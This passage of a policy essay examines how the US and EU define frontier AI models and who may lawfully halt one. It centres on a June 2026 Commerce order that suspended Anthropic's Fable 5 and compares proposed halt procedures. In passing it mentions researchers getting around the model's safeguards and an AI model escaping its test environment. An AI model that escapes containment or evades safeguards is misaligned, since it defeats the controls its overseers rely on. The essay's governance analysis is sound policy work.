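I expect the company would win, though it might regret winning. The judge would strike down the rule but leave the statute in place, so developers would have to guess which models counted as frontier until courts had decided enough cases to make the definition clear.

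Congress could add one sentence to the statute: "The agency shall define 'frontier model' by regulation, using training compute or any other measure of capability, so as to cover models that could materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and shall revise the definition as technology changes." A judge would then no longer ask what "frontier" means in ordinary English, because Congress would have told the agency to define it. The sentence would also give the agency clear authorisation and a principle at least as definite as "requisite to protect the public health".

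The words "any other measure" would matter if the agency later needed to change its threshold. *Legal Considerations* gives the example of an agency that has used a compute threshold for ten years when someone invents a kind of AI that needs very little compute. If the agency switched to a capability threshold under a vaguer law, a court might decide that Congress had never approved the expansion.

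The company would still have one serious argument, that the agency hadn't justified its number. A legislature can choose a number without explaining why, but the agency would need evidence that models between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 could add to the risk of a catastrophe, and it would have to answer the industry's main objections. A judge would probably defer to the agency's technical judgment if it did both, but the agency would deserve to lose if it had simply picked a number that sounded cautious.

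### Why Europe's panel can't change the number

The EU has a scientific panel of independent AI experts, but only the European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold. The EU's founding treaties let the legislature delegate to the Commission the power to amend parts of a law, but not its essential elements.

An older European case explains the caution about experts. In the 1950s, European steelmakers paid into a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal, and private-law bodies in Brussels worked out what each company owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged its bill, and in 1958 the European Court of Justice ruled that the authorities couldn't give such bodies wide discretion, because that would move responsibility to people the treaty hadn't chosen. The American telecoms fund survived a similar challenge in 2025 because its private company only gave advice.

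The European court has since become slightly less strict about delegating power to agencies. In 2014 it let the EU's financial markets agency ban short selling in emergencies, because the law set out precise conditions and gave the agency limited discretion. The EU might therefore be able to let an expert agency update a compute threshold by a fixed formula, but letting the agency decide how much risk Europeans should accept would give it far too much discretion.

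Congress couldn't copy the European Parliament's power to block a new threshold by its own vote. Nearly 300 provisions once gave Congress similar vetoes, until the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that it can overrule the executive only by passing a law. Both houses can still pass a law cancelling an agency's new AI threshold, but the president must sign it or they must override his veto. Since he can now fire the people who wrote the threshold, he will usually have approved of it.

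## Who should decide that a model must be halted

A president who fires regulators still has to wait for a rulemaking to change the threshold they set, but a single letter can be enough to halt a model. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both for every customer that night.

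### Nineteen days

Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic had offered it only to selected organisations since April. A few days before the order, the company released Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards, to the public. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards, and Amazon told the government.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even one working at Anthropic's offices. Lutnick gave no reasons, threatened civil and criminal penalties, and applied the requirement "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it blocked access for everyone.

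Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness and that other public models could do the same things. It argued that if the government applied this standard to everyone, no developer could release a new model. The administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) quotes a White House official who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed Anthropic on the technical point in an open letter. But the government published no evidence, so outsiders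 couldn't tell who was right.

On 26 June Lutnick let American organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to look for security risks, coordinate future releases with the government and report malicious use. Commerce published no criteria, so other developers couldn't learn why it had considered Fable 5 too dangerous on 12 June but safe enough on 30 June.

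The halt also harmed security. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, and that the order shut out people defending allied countries' computers. Halting a model is therefore not always the cautious choice.

### Export law as an off switch

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. It has sent many such letters to makers of chips and chipmaking tools that sell to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

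Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter relied on. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, covers exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that worry some factual basis. But the regulation concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. A pending bill in Congress would bring remote access under export control, which suggests its sponsors think the department lacks that power.

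Anthropic negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, argued among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling, which rejected a stretched reading of an older emergency law, would help that argument. But the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the ordinary review of agency action, so a challenger can't simply argue that the evidence was weak.

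### A threshold in a classified file

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that was supposed to handle such cases by agreement. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells agencies to set up a classified process for testing how well models hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Their developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. The order says it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

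The details were due by 1 August. The administration said it had finished on time but wouldn't publish the result, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People who attended briefings told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. It leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

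This coverage threshold lacks the main advantage of the 10^26 threshold, because developers have to ask the government whether a model is covered instead of working it out themselves. It is reasonable to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass and attackers could learn what to try. But as the Cato Institute (2026) points out, those reasons don't justify keeping the definition of a covered model secret.

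The scheme is also less voluntary than it sounds. Cato analyst Londoño, in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), calls it a disguised licensing system because a company that declines to take part now knows that export controls may follow. He dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process but concedes that the agency at least has to give reasons and allow appeals.

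### The proposals

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, a specialist who can't block the decision, so a politician has the final say.

An urgent case would start with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The Secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this step if the danger is too immediate to wait. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and rule. A final order needs a written finding of fact. A developer can challenge a final order only in the federal trial court in Washington, which may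 overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The penalty for violating either order is up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators can go to prison for up to 10 years.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) lists several options. One would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk and let it intervene only if a developer had skipped its required evaluations or done them badly, or if the developer or an independent evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. Another would require the agency to go to court for any remedy, though in an emergency it might be allowed to act first, and a court would then confirm or reverse its decision within a set time.

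Anthropic's draft bill, which the company was showing to lawmakers by October, would let a judge decide. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of disaster. No other federal department or official could suspend a model. CNA doesn't mention whether Commerce could halt one before going to the judge.

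The Atlantic Council piece recommends that the Commerce Department publish its criteria and that Congress then write them into law. CAISI, the government's model-testing centre, would examine the model, and the export-control bureau could restrict it only on the basis of a written finding from CAISI. Londoño wants a hearing before a judge.

| Design | Who decides | On what finding | How fast | For how long | What review |
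|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June | Commerce Secretary | None stated | Within 90 minutes | "Until further notice" | Courts, on narrow grounds |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order | Commerce Secretary | Preliminary view that there is an imminent catastrophic risk | At once, if urgent | Up to 45 days | Hearing at Commerce; courts for constitutional claims only |
| FRONTIER Act, final order | Commerce Secretary | Written finding of the same risk | After a hearing, or once the time to request one has passed | 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Federal trial court in Washington, then appeal |
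| Anthropic's June framework | Agency or court, depending on the option | Failed evaluation duties, or a reported risk of catastrophe | At once in emergencies, under one option | Set period unless a court agrees | Fast-track court review |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a bioweapon, cyberattack or loss of control | When the judge rules | Not reported | The judge rules before the halt |
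| Atlantic Council | Export-control bureau, if CAISI agrees | Written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" | After a published notice period | 30 days, renewable on new evidence | Appeal; Congress informed within 48 hours |
| Londoño | Judge, after a hearing | Clear, largely objective threshold for catastrophe | Not specified | Not specified | The hearing |

### The June order under each design

Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would still have made the decision. He would have had to tell Anthropic the basis for the order and what would get it lifted, and send Congress a copy by 15 June. He could also have restricted only certain uses of Fable 5, such as cybersecurity work, which would have spared most customers.

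But no court would have examined Lutnick's evidence. The bill allows ordinary court review of a provisional order only after the Secretary issues a final one, so a Secretary who lifts the order before then never has to defend it to a judge. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on 13 June, Lutnick would have had until 13 July to rule, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, well within the 45 days of a provisional order. Anthropic would have had much the same reason to negotiate as it did in June.

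The bill's definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is also looser than the term sounds. It means "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a large disaster. Read literally, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly, though in a case like June's it wouldn't get the chance.

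Lutnick might even have been able to send the same letter under the bill. The bill allows federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through its own procedure, and it makes any other order on those grounds unenforceable. But the June letter cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, which a future Secretary could argue is a different ground. Congress could close this gap by applying the procedure to any order that takes a released model away from the general public, whatever the stated reason.

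Anthropic's draft would have changed the outcome most. Commerce would have needed to persuade a judge that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. If the evidence was as weak as Anthropic says, the judge would probably have refused, and Fable 5 would have stayed on sale. If officials had stronger evidence that they hadn't shared with the company, they could have shown it to the judge in private.

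Amazon's researchers found the weakness, but they weren't Anthropic's appointed evaluator. Under the option in the June framework that limits the agency to listed violations, the agency couldn't have acted on their report until Anthropic or the evaluator reached the same conclusion. That is a serious flaw, because outsiders often find a product's faults first.

The Atlantic Council piece claims that its rules would have dramatically changed the episode, though it accepts that the restriction might still have happened. Congress would have seen a written finding by 14 June, and Anthropic could have appealed against it. The 30-day limit wouldn't have mattered, since the shutdown lasted 19 days. The proposed finding is too strict if Congress takes "ongoing harm" literally, because somebody would already have to be suffering it. A government that learns a model can help make a pathogen should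 be able to halt the model before anyone is infected.

Londoño's hearing would have given Anthropic a chance to answer the evidence before losing its customers. Fable 5's availability in the meantime would have depended on whether the judge could issue a temporary order.

### Speed and arbitrary power

A government that can stop a model in 90 minutes can use that power to contain a real emergency or to punish a company it dislikes. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Just Security reported speculation that the June order was part of the same conflict. This is unproven, but the government couldn't easily rebut it because it had not published its reasons.

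How far these two concerns conflict depends largely on how soon somebody independent checks the decision. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm that an immediate halt would prevent, c the daily cost of halting a safe model, and T the number of days before a reviewer can correct a mistake. Halting first is worthwhile if:

p × H > (1 − p) × c × T, or p > cT ÷ (H + cT)

Suppose a mistaken halt costs customers and the developer $50 million a day, and the feared cyberattack would do $1 billion of damage. If review takes 5 days, officials should halt the model when they think the danger is at least 20% likely to be real. If it takes 45 days, they should wait until they are about 69% sure. Faster review therefore makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence. (The formula assumes that the halt prevents all of the harm and that the reviewer gets the answer right.)

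If a pandemic would do $130 trillion of harm, it is worth risking a mistaken 45-day halt even when the chance of that pandemic is only 1 in 58,000. This is a good argument for letting someone act at once in such cases. But the same reasoning lets an official justify almost any halt by naming a big enough disaster, so somebody else has to check whether there is any evidence for the danger.

An AI statute could copy a procedure from American aviation law. When the Federal Aviation Administration suspends an airline's or a pilot's certificate in an emergency, the suspension takes effect immediately. The holder then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether the emergency is real, and the board must rule within 5 days. On that timetable, Anthropic would have had a ruling by 19 June. For AI models, a federal judge could review the emergency,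 and would need to decide only whether the government had credible evidence of an urgent danger, which is easier than choosing a threshold.

Going to a judge first isn't always slow. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The order lasts 14 days, and the judge can usually extend it once. In March 1979 the government asked a judge in Wisconsin to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He issued a restraining order the next day and a longer injunction later that month, saying that wrongly ruling against the government could lead to nuclear annihilation. The government dropped the case in September, after a newspaper published much the same information.

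That case suggests that judges will act quickly and cautiously when the government describes a big enough disaster. It also suggests that they may defer too much, since the writer had worked from unclassified sources. Anthropic similarly argued that other models could already do what Fable 5 did, and a judge with a few hours to decide would struggle to assess that claim. Speech is another complication, because courts are usually hostile to orders that stop it in advance. Londoño (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that loosely limited powers over AI companies threaten constitutionally protected expression.

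### What Anthropic wants

Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer. Commerce took away its best models for most of June, and four months later the company was circulating a bill that would have required Commerce to convince a judge first. The proposal could still be right, and Anthropic has long said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The bill would protect Anthropic from an unfair Commerce Secretary, but it would also make it harder for a fair one to halt a careless developer's model.

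Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading developers' proposals, but was weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Ramzanali and Lenhart criticise the draft for putting obstacles in the way of blocking a model and for having developers pay evaluators, though it wouldn't let the fee depend on the result. MeriTalk reports that, a month before news of the draft broke, Casar rejected relying only on company-funded auditors. He wants a federal agency for AI, as the country had for nuclear weapons.

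The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, so its critics can fairly ask whether the draft is strong enough. In his November essay, Amodei went further than the draft and proposed an agency that could stop a model even when no disaster was imminent.

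Both bills may also set too high a threshold for halting a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the government would hear about many incidents but could act only on large ones. A developer would have to report a model that broke out of its test environment even if it did no damage, but the Secretary could halt that model only by linking the escape to a possible disaster on the scale the bill defines. After the attack on Hugging Face, officials might reasonably have wanted to stop OpenAI's tests for a week without having to argue that 50 people could have died.

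### If the government won't act

The June episode gives reason to worry that the government will halt too much, but it could also halt too little. Three months later, Trump called warnings of AI catastrophe a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, only Commerce can start the process on the federal side, so if the Secretary shares the president's view, an evaluator's report of imminent danger can go unanswered. A better statute would let the evaluator or a state attorney general take the report to the judge if Commerce doesn't respond within a few days.

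State courts offer another route. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. The judge could then order the company to stop unsafe tests. This route is slow, though, since California didn't sue until November over an attack that happened in July.

Congress can halt a single product by law, as it did with TikTok. An April 2024 law gave the app's Chinese owner about nine months to sell it or lose access to the American market. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, two days before the deadline. President Trump then declined to enforce it while he arranged a sale, which took another year. A legislature has the clearest authority to ban a product, but it is too slow for an emergency and depends on the executive to carry out the ban.

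The developer has to be able to carry out a halt order, whoever gives it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening because the model ran on computers under its control. If it had published the weights, people would have kept running their own copies, and neither Lutnick nor a judge could have recalled them. Any decision to stop an open model therefore has to be made before release, but the White House framework doesn't cover open models.
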